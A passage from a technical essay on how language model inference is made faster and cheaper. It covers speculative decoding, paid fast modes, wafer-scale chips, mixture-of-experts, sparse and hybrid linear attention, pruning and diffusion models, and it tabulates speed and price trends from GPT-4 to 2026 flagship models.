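| Llama 3 70B | 69 | $0.52 | 127 |
| with speculative decoding | 95 | $0.51 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 35 | $6.54 | 80 |
| with speculative decoding | 71 | $7.33 | 26 |

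The larger model gains more because the same draft model adds proportionally less to its running time. Erdil also found that the fastest commercial service for Llama 3 70B was faster at its price than the theoretical model allowed without speculative decoding or a similar technique, so ordinary services probably use one already.

### Better draft models and multi-token prediction

The acceptance rate for a token is the sum, over all possible tokens, of the smaller of p and q, which is 0.8 in the cat example. The rate therefore depends on how closely the draft model resembles the large model, not on how good its own answers are. Distillation trains for this resemblance directly.

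In *DistillSpec*, Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2023) distilled draft models from the large models they would assist, using text the draft models had written. This made speculative decoding 10–45% faster than with ordinary draft models. One draft model distilled on school mathematics also gave an average gain of 26% on 23 other kinds of task. They then distilled the large model itself into a smaller one and paired it with a distilled draft model. This made output 6 to 10 times as fast, but it required replacing the original model and slightly reduced quality.

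Developers can also build the drafting into the large model. In multi-token prediction, they train the model to predict several upcoming tokens at each position. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024) trained models to predict four tokens at a time and used the extra predictions as a draft.

DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, predicts two tokens in each pass. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the second is accepted 85–90% of the time, so each pass yields about 1.85 to 1.9 tokens. The measured speedup was 1.8 times, so drafting the second token added very little time.

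*Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) adds multi-token prediction to an existing model and reports speedups of 1.5 to 5.2 times, with the highest in programming and mathematics. But these figures are based on tokens per pass and exclude the extra time each pass takes.

*Beneath the Tokens* (Sah, 2026) tested Google's Gemma 4 E4B on one GPU, with a companion model that guesses two tokens per round. Across 360 requests, each round produced 2.37 to 2.60 tokens, but output was only 1.91 to 2.19 times as fast. Dividing the tokens per round by the speedup suggests that a round took about a fifth longer than an ordinary pass, with the extra time spent proposing, sampling and checking tokens. Because the requests were sent one at a time, the test does not show how much of the gain would remain in a large batch.

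### Anthropic's fast mode

Anthropic has sold serial speed as a separate product since February 2026. Its fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 generated tokens up to 2.5 times as fast and cost six times as much per token, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. Anthropic's documentation page *Fast mode* describes it as the same model in a faster configuration with no change in capabilities, so the difference in price is for speed alone.

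The premium fell to two times the standard price with Opus 4.8 in May 2026 and was still two in November, when Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* listed prices for both speeds. The table gives dollars per million input and output tokens:

| Model | Standard price | Fast price | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | $5 / $25 | $30 / $150 | 6 |
| Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | $5 / $25 | $10 / $50 | 2 |
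| Opus 5.5 (November 2026) | $4 / $20 | $8 / $40 | 2 |
| Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | $8 / $40 | $16 / $80 | 2 |

In November, the fast version of Opus 5.5 cost the same per token as the standard version of Fable 5.2, so customers could choose between a faster model and a more capable one.

Goedecke's blog post *Two different tricks for fast LLM inference* puts the standard speed of Opus 4.6 at about 65 tokens a second. At that speed, a reply of 30,000 tokens takes 7.7 minutes, compared with 3.1 in fast mode. In February, fast mode added $3.75 to the output cost of such a reply, or about $49 for each hour of waiting saved. At Opus 5.5's prices it would add 60 cents, which is about $8 an hour if that model's standard speed is similar.

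Input tokens add to the cost, especially for users who switch mid-conversation, because Anthropic then charges the full fast price for the entire conversation so far. With 500,000 tokens of context on Fable 5.2, the switch alone costs $8.

Anthropic does not disclose how fast mode works. Goedecke first attributed it to smaller batches, then added a reader's suggestion that Anthropic uses more aggressive speculative decoding, with longer drafts and more discarded tokens. Both explanations fit Anthropic's statement that fast mode speeds up output but does not shorten the wait for the first token. Faster chips could also explain the speedup.

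The price does not identify the method, because in the Llama 2 example a similar gain in speed cost anywhere from 17% more to over three times as much, depending on the original batch size. Anthropic keeps separate caches and rate limits for the two speeds, which suggests separate groups of machines, but that setup would be consistent with several methods. The description "same model" also leaves open whether the numerical precision is the same.

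It seems safe to conclude that a provider can make a leading model up to 2.5 times as fast without replacing it with a weaker one. If Anthropic isn't selling at a loss, it can do so for at most twice the standard price.

The drop in the premium from six to two is harder to interpret. It could reflect lower costs, a smaller profit margin or competition. Newer hardware is a plausible cause, because it has raised throughput most at high output speeds. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, found that Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, which links 72 GPUs, had 20 times the throughput of H100s when each user received 40 tokens a second, and 100 times at 120 tokens a second.

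### Codex-Spark and wafer-scale chips

OpenAI took a different approach in the same month, when *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) presented a smaller version of its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex, running on chips made by Cerebras. The smaller model generated more than 1,000 tokens a second, about 15 times Goedecke's figure for the full model.

Both the model and the chip had changed, so we can't tell from the speedup how much each contributed. The smaller model was also clearly weaker. It scored 58.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, compared with 77.3% for GPT-5.3-Codex, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has yet another new coding model*.

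The chip is fast because it keeps the weights in on-chip memory. A GPU stores them in separate memory chips next to the processor. The processor also has much faster memory of its own, but only about 50 MB of it on an H100. Holding the 140 GB of a 70-billion-parameter model there would take about 2,800 H100s, and the communication delays between them would outweigh any gain.

Chip makers normally cut a disc of silicon, called a wafer, into dozens of processors. Cerebras makes the whole wafer into one chip with 44 GB of on-chip memory, so four wafers can hold the same model. Reading the weights then takes far less time, and the chips need to exchange data far less often.

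Goedecke originally assumed that Spark had to fit on a single wafer, but corrected this after readers pointed out that Cerebras already served a model with about 355 billion parameters at 1,000 tokens a second. In May 2026, Cerebras ran Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters, at 981 tokens a second. VentureBeat (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis verified this figure, which was 6.7 times the speed of the fastest GPU provider.

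The main drawback is the number of wafers a large model needs. *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, 2026) gives the example of Kimi K3, which has about 3 trillion parameters at 4 bits each. Its weights take up 1.5 terabytes, enough to fill 35 wafers without counting the KV cache. OpenAI wrote in February that GPUs still produced the most cost-effective tokens for general use.

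A better test of the chip itself came in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* announced that GPT-5.6 Sol, then its leading model, could generate up to 750 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware, up to 14 times its standard speed. According to Cerebras, only the hardware differs from OpenAI's standard service, and the weights, precision and reasoning settings are the same. Both companies have an interest in the result, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new Ultrafast mode runs GPT-5.6 Sol 14 times faster* reported that the service began as a preview for a small group of customers. The result still suggests that specialised chips can speed up a leading model far more than Anthropic's fast mode does.

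### Why tasks speed up less than tokens

A 14-fold increase in output speed does not make a task 14 times as short. In the announcement of Spark, OpenAI estimates the duration of a programming task as the sum of four parts:

- the number of output tokens divided by the output speed;
- the number of prompt tokens divided by the prefill speed;
- the time that tools take to run, such as a program's tests;
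- network delays.

Faster decoding shortens only the first part. Suppose that a task takes ten minutes, of which seven go on output, one on prefill, one and a half on tools and half a minute on the network:

| Output speed | Output time (min) | Everything else (min) | Total (min) | Speedup of the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | – |
| 2.5 times | 2.8 | 3.0 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
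| 14 times | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |

Spark shows a similar pattern. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, it took two to three minutes to reach about the same accuracy that GPT-5.3-Codex reached in 15 to 17, according to The Decoder. Spark was roughly six times as fast on the tasks, although it generates output 15 times as fast. The comparison is approximate because the two models may write different numbers of tokens, and Spark makes small edits by default and runs tests only if the user asks.

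Delays that hardly matter for a slow model become important for a fast one. During a network delay of 0.2 seconds, a model running at 65 tokens a second could generate 13 tokens, while one running at 1,000 could generate 200. While preparing Spark, OpenAI therefore reworked the connection between its servers and users' computers. It reports that this reduced the overhead of each round trip by 80% and halved the wait for the first token.

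Time spent correcting mistakes can also cancel the gain in speed. Goedecke argues that six times the speed isn't worth it if the model makes 20% more mistakes, because users spend most of their time dealing with mistakes rather than waiting for output. Spark failed nearly twice as many Terminal-Bench tasks as the full model. A failed attempt wastes little time if a program can detect it and try again, but a lot if a person has to find the error.

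## Which architecture changes make a model faster?

A developer can change a model's architecture so that the chips read fewer weights or less cache for each token. Smaller batches, faster chips and speculative decoding speed up a model without changing its architecture.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Each layer of a transformer has an attention step followed by a feed-forward block, and these blocks contain most of the model's weights. A mixture-of-experts model uses many smaller blocks, called experts, instead of one large one. A small network in each layer, called the router, scores the experts for the current token, and only the highest-scoring experts process it.

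Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion for each token, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*. The router picks 16 of the 896 experts in a layer. At two operations per active parameter, processing a token takes 208 billion operations, compared with 5.6 trillion in a dense model of the same total size. This 27-fold reduction in operations applies at any batch size.

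The saving in memory reads depends on the batch, because the chips must read an expert if even one request needs it. If the router chose at random, a batch of B requests would use this share of the experts:

1 − (1 − 16 ÷ 896)^B

The dimensions on the model card imply that the selectable experts contain about 2.72 trillion parameters. In every pass, the chips read the remaining 55 billion or so, including those in the attention layers.

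| Requests in batch | Experts used (%) | Parameters read (billion) | Share of the model read (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 104 | 4 |
| 10 | 16.5 | 504 | 18 |
| 50 | 59.4 | 1,670 | 60 |
| 100 | 83.5 | 2,330 | 84 |
| 300 | 99.6 | 2,770 | 100 |

Real routers do not choose experts at random, so the true shares are probably somewhat lower. In a community test on a Mac, listed on oMLX's *Kimi-Linear-48B-A3B-Instruct*, a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters generated 92.5 tokens a second for one request and a total of 327 for eight at once, 3.5 times as many. With a dense model, the total could rise almost eightfold, because the eight requests would share every weight.

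Someone who runs such a model alone gets roughly the speed of a small model but needs enough memory to hold a large one. A provider with large batches does less arithmetic but still reads nearly all the weights from memory, so it needs much larger batches to keep its chips busy. At the same precision, a model that uses a twenty-seventh of its weights becomes limited by arithmetic, rather than by memory reading, at about 8,000 requests, compared with 300 for a dense model. This favours large installations, and Moonshot AI's product site lists a recommended minimum of 64 chips for K3 (Kimi, 2026).

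A sparse model can match the quality of a dense one with far more active parameters. Alibaba Cloud reports that the base version of Qwen3-Next, with 80 billion parameters and 3 billion active, outperforms the dense Qwen3-32B and took less than a tenth of the GPU hours to train. Qwen3-Next does about a tenth as much arithmetic per token as Qwen3-32B but needs 2.5 times the memory.

### Why long contexts are slow

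Mixture-of-experts layers do not shrink the KV cache, which belongs to the attention layers. Each attention layer contains several heads, which search the earlier text in parallel. For a new token, a head computes a query, compares it with the key of every earlier token, and averages those tokens' values, giving the most weight to the best matches.

In prefill, doubling the length of a prompt quadruples the number of comparisons. In decode, the chip rereads a cache that grows with every token of context:

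cache per token = 2 × layers × stored heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 stands for keys and values. If a model has 80 layers, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number, and it stores keys and values for 64 heads, each token adds 2.6 MB and a context of 100,000 tokens takes up 262 GB. That is nearly twice the size of a 70-billion-parameter model's weights, and a single user would need six H100s to hold the weights and this context.

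Grouped-query attention reduces this by letting several query heads share one set of keys and values. With 8 stored heads instead of 64, each token adds 0.33 MB and the same context takes 33 GB. Qwen3-Next has the same 8-to-1 ratio, with 16 query heads and 2 stored heads, according to FriendliAI's *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct*.

DeepSeek uses multi-head latent attention, which stores one compressed set of numbers per token in each layer, from which each head derives its own keys and values. DeepSeek-V3 stores 576 numbers per token in each layer, whereas separate keys and values for its 128 heads would take 32,768. Over its 61 layers, the compressed numbers take 0.07 MB per token, or 7 GB for 100,000 tokens.

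### Sparse attention

A smaller cache still grows with the context, and the chip still reads all of it. Sparse attention reads only the parts that seem relevant. DeepSeek added it to an existing model, V3.1, to make *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). For each new token, the attention step now works in three stages:

1. A small component, the indexer, gives every earlier token a relevance score. It has few heads and works at 8-bit precision, so this takes little computation.
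2. The software selects the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.
3. The main attention heads read the cache entries of those tokens only.

At a context of 128,000 tokens, the main heads read about a sixty-fourth of the cache. The server still has to store the whole cache, because any token might become relevant later. The indexer still scores every earlier token, so its total work grows with the square of the prompt's length.

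The change had little effect on quality. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports similar scores on short and long tasks, closely matched ratings from human users, and a four-point gain over V3.1 on an independent test of long-context reasoning.

For V4, DeepSeek also reduced what the server stores. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, some layers merge the cache entries of every few tokens into one, then use an indexer to select which merged entries to read. Other layers merge far more tokens into each entry and read them all. Both kinds keep the most recent tokens uncompressed because these usually matter most.

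With a million tokens of context, the larger V4 model needs 27% of V3.2's arithmetic per token and 10% of its cache, although it has more active parameters. The cache is about 2% of the size it would be with grouped-query attention, 8 stored heads and 16-bit numbers. Lower precision alone would have produced nearly half of that reduction. It is harder to judge how much the compression lowers quality, because DeepSeek trained V4 from scratch on new data and does not report results for a version with full attention.

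### Hybrids with linear attention

Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a state, a table of numbers whose size never changes, and updates it with every token. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes the update in Kimi Delta Attention, the version used in Kimi K3. The layer looks up the value that the state currently gives for the new token's key, subtracts it from the token's actual value and writes the difference into the state. Older information gradually decays. In Moonshot AI's design, each head's state contains 128 × 128 numbers, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens in an ordinary head of the same size.

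A state this small cannot hold every detail of a long text, so purely linear models are poor at copying passages and finding exact facts. Developers therefore combine linear layers with a few full-attention layers, which can look up any earlier token. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) found that the median share of full-attention layers in seven hybrid models from 2026 was a quarter. In Kimi K3, 24 of the 93 layers use full attention.

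The best evidence on quality comes from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*. The team at Moonshot AI trained models with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. One used full attention in every layer, in the form of multi-head latent attention, and the others were hybrids with three linear layers for each full one. These are some of the scores:

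| Benchmark | Full attention | Hybrid with an older linear design | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.7 | 81.7 | 83.9 |
| RULER (retrieval from long texts) | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| LongBench v2 (reasoning over long texts) | 36.1 | 32.6 | 35.0 |
| Average of the long-context tests | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

Kimi Linear matched or beat full attention on most tests, but the older hybrid was worse on long texts, so the result depends on which linear design is used. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, a paper from outside Moonshot AI, supports this. It reports that switching from the older design to Kimi's improved mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 points in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters.

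Moonshot AI also tried other ratios of linear to full attention layers in a smaller model. *Kimi Linear* reports a perplexity on unseen text of 5.77 with full attention in every layer, 5.65 with three linear layers per full layer, and 5.82 with fifteen. A moderate proportion of linear layers seems to do no harm, at least at this scale.

The speed gain depends heavily on context length. Prefill took about as long as with full attention up to 16,000 tokens, but was 2.3 times as fast at 512,000 and 2.9 times as fast at a million. Decoding at a million tokens was 2.3 times as fast with the same batch size. At a fixed batch size, the decoding speedup can't exceed four times, because a quarter of the layers still have a cache that grows with context. *Kimi Linear* also gives a higher figure of 6.3 times, which assumes that the provider uses the freed memory for additional requests. That figure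 describes throughput more than the speed a single user would notice.

Qwen3-Next shows a similar pattern. Only 12 of its 48 layers have a cache that grows with context length, so the cache for 100,000 tokens takes up about 2.5 GB. Alibaba Cloud reports more than 10 times the throughput of Qwen3-32B beyond 32,000 tokens, while Weights & Biases' *Qwen3-Next* reports about 4 times the decoding throughput at 4,000 tokens. Qwen3-Next also has a tenth as many active parameters as Qwen3-32B, so these figures do not measure the effect of hybrid attention alone.

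A model can also combine sparse and linear attention. In August 2026, Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) describes as a preview of its next generation. It has 36 linear layers and 12 sparse ones, and each sparse layer reads at most 2,051 earlier tokens. The model also has a lookup table with 51 billion parameters for common two- and three-token phrases. Each token uses only 16 rows of the table, so the server can keep the table in cheaper memory outside the GPU. In a test on four H200s, moving the table there left speed unchanged and made room for 79% more cache.

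### Changing a model that already exists

Developers normally choose the experts and the cache layout before they train a model. But they can also speed up a finished model by removing or replacing some of its parts, then training it for a while to repair the damage. DeepSeek-V3.2 was made this way. The simplest version of this method is pruning.

Nvidia's Minitron method shrinks a model by pruning and distillation. The developer runs about a thousand sample texts through the model to estimate how much each layer, head and neuron contributes to the output, and removes the least important ones. Distillation then trains the smaller model to match the original's token probabilities. Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* to turn a 15-billion-parameter model into models with 8 and 4 billion parameters.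 Each needed up to 40 times fewer training tokens than a model trained from scratch.

In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024), the same group halved Llama 3.1 8B in two ways. One version lost half of its 32 layers and ran 2.7 times as fast as the original. The other kept all its layers but made them narrower, and ran 1.8 times as fast. This fits Erdil's formula, in which removing layers gives more speed than reducing width. Removing layers also reduced quality more. On school mathematics, the original scored 48.6, the narrower model 41.2 and the one with fewer layers 16.8.

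Nvidia's later *Puzzle* (Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues, 2024) chooses parts more selectively. It tests alternatives for every block of a model, such as attention with fewer key-value heads, a narrower feed-forward block or no block. A search program then finds the combination that best preserves quality at a given speed. Applied to Llama 3.1 70B, this produced a 51-billion-parameter model with 2.2 times the original's throughput and 98.4% of its benchmark accuracy.

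Other researchers replace attention layers with layers that use less compute or memory. In *The Mamba in the Llama* (2024), Wang, Paliotta and colleagues replaced three quarters of the attention layers in Llama models with Mamba layers, which also keep a fixed-size state. They initialised the new layers from the old attention weights. After distillation, the hybrid performed about as well as the original in chat tests. *Zebra-Llama* (2025) replaced every attention layer with either a Mamba layer or multi-head latent attention.

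| Original model | Change | Retraining (billion tokens) | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Narrower layers | 94 | 1.8 times the throughput | 5 points on MMLU, a knowledge test |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Half the layers removed | 94 | 2.7 times the throughput | 7 points on MMLU |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Blocks chosen by Puzzle | 45 | 2.2 times the throughput | 1.6% of average accuracy |
| Llama 8B | All attention replaced (Zebra-Llama) | 11 | Cache 97% smaller | Up to 3% of average accuracy |
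| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Sparse attention added | 946 | 64 times fewer cache entries read at 128,000 tokens | None clearly measured |

All of these runs used far fewer tokens than the roughly 15 trillion on which Meta and DeepSeek trained the original models. The small losses from replacing attention call for some caution, because Zebra-Llama's figure comes from short, mostly multiple-choice questions. These hardly test whether a model can find a detail in a long document, the task at which fixed-size states are weakest. DeepSeek did test long contexts, and it used far more retraining than the others.

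### Diffusion language models

Apart from drafts, all the models above write one token at a time, whereas a diffusion language model writes many at once. It starts with a block of blanks, predicts every blank in one pass, keeps the predictions with the highest probabilities and repeats the process for the rest. If it fills a block of 64 tokens in 16 passes, it produces an average of four tokens per pass.

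The model makes errors because it fills several blanks at once without knowing what the others will contain. Suppose two adjacent blanks should read "New York" or "Los Angeles" with equal probability. If the model picks both words in the same pass, it writes "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. It can avoid this by filling fewer blanks per pass, which makes it slower. Speculative decoding avoids this problem because the large model checks every guess in order.

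Each pass also processes the whole block, so diffusion takes more arithmetic per token. As with speculative decoding, the extra arithmetic adds almost no time for a single user but a lot in large batches. The ordinary KV cache doesn't work within a block, because earlier tokens can depend on later ones. Many recent models therefore write blocks from left to right and cache the finished ones.

Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion reached 1,479 tokens a second in May 2025. By Google's figures, it scored slightly higher than the small Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite on LiveCodeBench (30.9% against 28.5%) but much lower on graduate-level science questions (40.4% against 56.5%). In February 2026, the American company Inception released Mercury 2, a diffusion model that reasons before it answers. Inception reported a speed of about 1,000 tokens a second on Blackwell GPUs and compared the model's quality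 with that of small, fast models such as Claude Haiku 4.5.

Developers can also convert ordinary models into diffusion models. *LLaDA2.0* (2025), from the Chinese company Ant Group, reports 535 tokens a second for a converted model with 100 billion parameters, compared with 256 for the ordinary model it came from. This twofold speedup is a more realistic estimate of diffusion's contribution than the headline speeds, which also depend on model size and hardware.

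Ordinary models have become nearly as fast as diffusion models. PyTorch's *Up to 580tps! New Speed Record of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on GPU* (2026) reports 580 tokens a second for a model with 397 billion parameters. Diffusion models are still faster than most services on GPUs, but those with published results compete with small models, and none has matched a frontier model.

### Why the gains do not simply multiply

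Combining a method that makes a model four times as fast with one that makes it twice as fast may not make it eight times as fast. The combined speedup depends on which part of the work each method reduces.

Return to the 70-billion-parameter model with 8 stored heads, and suppose that ten users each have 100,000 tokens of context. For each token, the chips read 140 GB of weights and 328 GB of cache. Four-bit precision reduces the weights to a quarter, and a hybrid with three linear layers per full layer does the same for the cache:

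| Change | Weights (GB) | Cache (GB) | Total (GB) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 328 | 468 | – |
| 4-bit weights | 35 | 328 | 363 | 1.3 |
| Hybrid attention | 140 | 82 | 222 | 2.1 |
| Both | 35 | 82 | 117 | 4.0 |

Together they give a gain of more than 2.7, the product of their separate gains, because each removes the bottleneck that limited the other. Hybrid attention would add almost no speed with one user and a short prompt.

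When two methods rely on the same spare capacity, their combined speedup is less than the product of their separate speedups. Speculative decoding relies on checking several drafted tokens in little more time than it takes to generate one, but in a mixture-of-experts model each drafted token may need different experts, so the chips have more parameters to read. If experts are chosen at random, checking four guesses for one Kimi K3 user means reading 290 billion parameters instead of 104 billion, so the pass takes 2.8 times as long. With the 3.4 tokens per pass from the earlier example, the speedup is only 1.2, even if drafting takes no time. With 100 requests in the batch, the chips read most of the experts anyway, and the speedup is about 2.8. Speculative decoding therefore works better with a fairly large batch in this model, although it works best with small batches in a dense model.

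The methods can also interfere with each other in software. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the indexer determines how long a sparse layer takes once the context exceeds a few thousand tokens, and speculative decoding would run the indexer again for every drafted token. LMSYS avoided this by reusing one indexer selection for the whole draft, which did not change how many guesses the large model accepted. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026) describes a related problem in V4, whose merged cache entries depend on all the tokens that went into them. Drafts with several alternative continuations therefore need separate bookkeeping for each continuation.

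Linear attention complicates prefix caching, in which a server saves the cache of a prompt and reuses it for later requests that begin with the same text. With ordinary attention, the server can reuse the cache for any part of that shared beginning. A linear layer keeps only its latest state, so the server must have saved a copy at some point within the shared text. *KVBuffer* (2026) notes that developers designed most serving techniques for ordinary attention, and Moonshot AI had to write its own version of prefix caching for K3. It was worth the effort, since Kimi reports that more than 90% of the input in coding work comes from the cache, at a price of $0.30 per million tokens instead of $3.00.

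Finally, a model also spends time on work other than reading weights or cache. LMSYS measured 540 tokens a second for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with one user on four B200s, at 3.3 tokens per round, so each round took about 6 milliseconds. The 6 billion active parameters take up about 3.4 GB at 4 bits, which the four chips can read in roughly 0.1 milliseconds. Even allowing for the extra experts that drafted tokens need, reading weights takes up a small part of the round. Most of the rest probably goes on drafting and on fixed delays within and between the chips, which sparser experts and smaller caches don't shorten.

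## How much faster and cheaper have successive models become?

### From GPT-4 to GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it charged $60 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo, its successor, cost $30, and by November 2024 the current version of GPT-4o cost $10. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) also shows a rise in serial speed, from at most about 55 tokens a second for GPT-4 Turbo to between 100 and 150 for GPT-4o.

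The cheaper models were also better, at least on benchmarks. Epoch AI tested all three on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions where random guessing scores 25%. GPT-4 scored 31%, GPT-4 Turbo 47% and GPT-4o 48%.

OpenAI has not published the size of any of these models. Erdil inferred GPT-4o's size from its speed and price:

1. He started from GPT-4, which he puts at 1.8 trillion parameters.
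2. He calculated how fast and how cheaply H200 GPUs, at $3 an hour each, could serve GPT-4 and imaginary smaller versions of it.
3. He looked for the size at which OpenAI could comfortably exceed 100 tokens a second and still make a plausible profit at $10 per million tokens.

The estimate was roughly 200 billion parameters, about an eighth of GPT-4's size. Erdil warns that this could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which gives a range of about 100 to 400 billion.

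The square-root rule gives a rough check. GPT-4o was 1.8 to 2.7 times as fast as GPT-4 Turbo, which suggests it was three to seven times smaller. But the rule applies to dense models running on their ideal number of chips, and GPT-4 Turbo may itself have been smaller than GPT-4.

A model's speed is weak evidence of its size. Anthropic's fast mode makes the same model up to 2.5 times as fast, which is nearly the whole difference in speed between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. Price helps in estimating size only if the profit margin is known. Erdil guessed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which generated about 60 tokens a second at $15 per million tokens, had 400 billion parameters. He also calculated that a very well-optimised service might have broken even running the full GPT-4 at that speed and price, so his lower figure for Sonnet depends on the assumption that Anthropic charged a large markup.

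Erdil did not expect models to keep shrinking. Part of the decline was a one-time correction, after researchers found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of training text. Better hardware also makes larger models affordable. He gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation, which he expected in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that sizes would then grow less than tenfold over three years.

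The first forecast is hard to score without published model sizes, but it seems to have been right about the direction but too early about the timing. In Epoch AI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (February 2025) took 54 seconds per GPQA question, three to five times as long as versions of GPT-4o, so it was probably much larger. GPT-4.1 (April) took 10 seconds and Claude Sonnet 4 (May) took 12.

The signs of growth are clearer in 2026. Willison wrote that Claude Fable 5 "feels big" in its speed, its cost and how much it knows. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes Anthropic as building larger, slower models while other companies choose speed and lower cost. The sizes of open models are public, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 1.6 times Erdil's figure for GPT-4. That is far below the tenfold growth in his second forecast, which runs until about 2028.

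### Output speed at the frontier

GPT-4o's speed was an exception among leading models. The table below lists flagship models first, then small models. Most input prices up to 2025 come from *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), a study of list prices. The capability figures are GPQA scores up to 2025 and scores on Artificial Analysis' current index for 2026. A dash means no comparable figure is available.

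| Model | Release | Tokens per second | Price per million tokens, input / output | GPQA (%) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | – | $30 / $60 | 31 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | up to 55 | $10 / $30 | 42–47 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 60 | – / $15 | 54 | – |
| GPT-4o (November version) | November 2024 | 100–150 | – / $10 | 48 | – |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | December 2025 | 64 | – | 71 | – |
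| Claude Opus 5 | Summer 2026 | 53 | $5 / $25 | – | 44 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 62 | $10 / $50 | – | 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 45 | $10 / $50 | – | 57 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | – | $8 / $40 | – | 65 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | – | $0.15 / – | 38 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | – | $0.10 / – | 64 | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 204–284 | $1.50 / $9 | – | – |
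| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | July 2026 | 327 | – | – | 12 |

At standard settings, the flagship models of 2026 are about as fast as GPT-4 Turbo was. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 tokens a second for Opus 5. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives 62, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives 45 to 49, depending on the reasoning setting. GPT-5.2 ran at a similar speed, 64 tokens a second according to Dataconomy's *GPT-5.2 (Non-reasoning)*.

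Small differences between these figures mean little because measured speeds vary. Artificial Analysis recorded 54 tokens a second for GPT-6 Astra on another occasion. Epoch AI notes that for most models with the best combinations of speed and accuracy, the middle half of speed readings over three months covered a range 10 to 50 tokens a second wide. If flagship speed had doubled every year since 2023, the increase would still be obvious.

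Chips and serving software improved greatly over the same period. Providers seem to have used the gains to run more capable models at about the same speed as before or to lower their costs, and to charge extra for faster output through products such as fast mode.

Small models are much faster than large ones. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* lists 327 tokens a second, about seven times the speed of GPT-6 Astra. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, Dataconomy's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* reports 284 tokens a second and *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* reports 204. The second article also reports that the model cost three times as much as its predecessor, so a new version of a small model is not always cheaper.

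### Time to reach a given score

Output speed leaves out how much a model writes. Epoch AI measured the average time that about 100 models took to answer a question, with all tests run in 2025. From its data one can compare an older model with a newer one that scored the same on GPQA:

| Score (%) | Older model | Seconds per question | Newer model | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 30.8 | Gemini 1.5 Flash (September 2024) | 3.2 |
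| 49 | GPT-4o (May 2024) | 10.0 | GPT-4.1 nano (April 2025) | 5.6 |
| 76 | o1, medium setting (December 2024) | 52.9 | Grok-3 mini, low setting (April 2025) | 23.6 |

In each case, a newer and presumably smaller model gave equally good answers two to ten times as fast. These pairs are only examples, and providers may have been running the older models on older hardware by 2025.

The most accurate models became slower. GPT-4o scored 49% at 10 seconds a question in May 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, scored 84% but took 61 seconds, because it reasoned at length before answering.

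Epoch AI also estimated how much longer users have to wait for more accurate answers. It kept only the models that were faster than every more accurate model, and fitted a line to the logarithms of their error rates and times. Halving the error rate took 6.0 times as long on GPQA, 2.8 times as long on practice problems for the AIME mathematics competition, and 1.7 times as long on MATH Level 5, an easier set of mathematics problems. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash took 6 seconds per GPQA question and got 36% wrong, while Gemini 2.5 Pro took ten times as long and got 16% wrong.

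The fits are close, but each uses only 8 to 12 models, most of them from OpenAI and Google. Excluding those two companies' models raises the factor for GPQA to 8.9. Of the 19 models that appear on at least one of the three lists, 12 had "flash", "mini" or "nano" in their names, so users who wanted the best accuracy within a few seconds mostly had to choose a small model.

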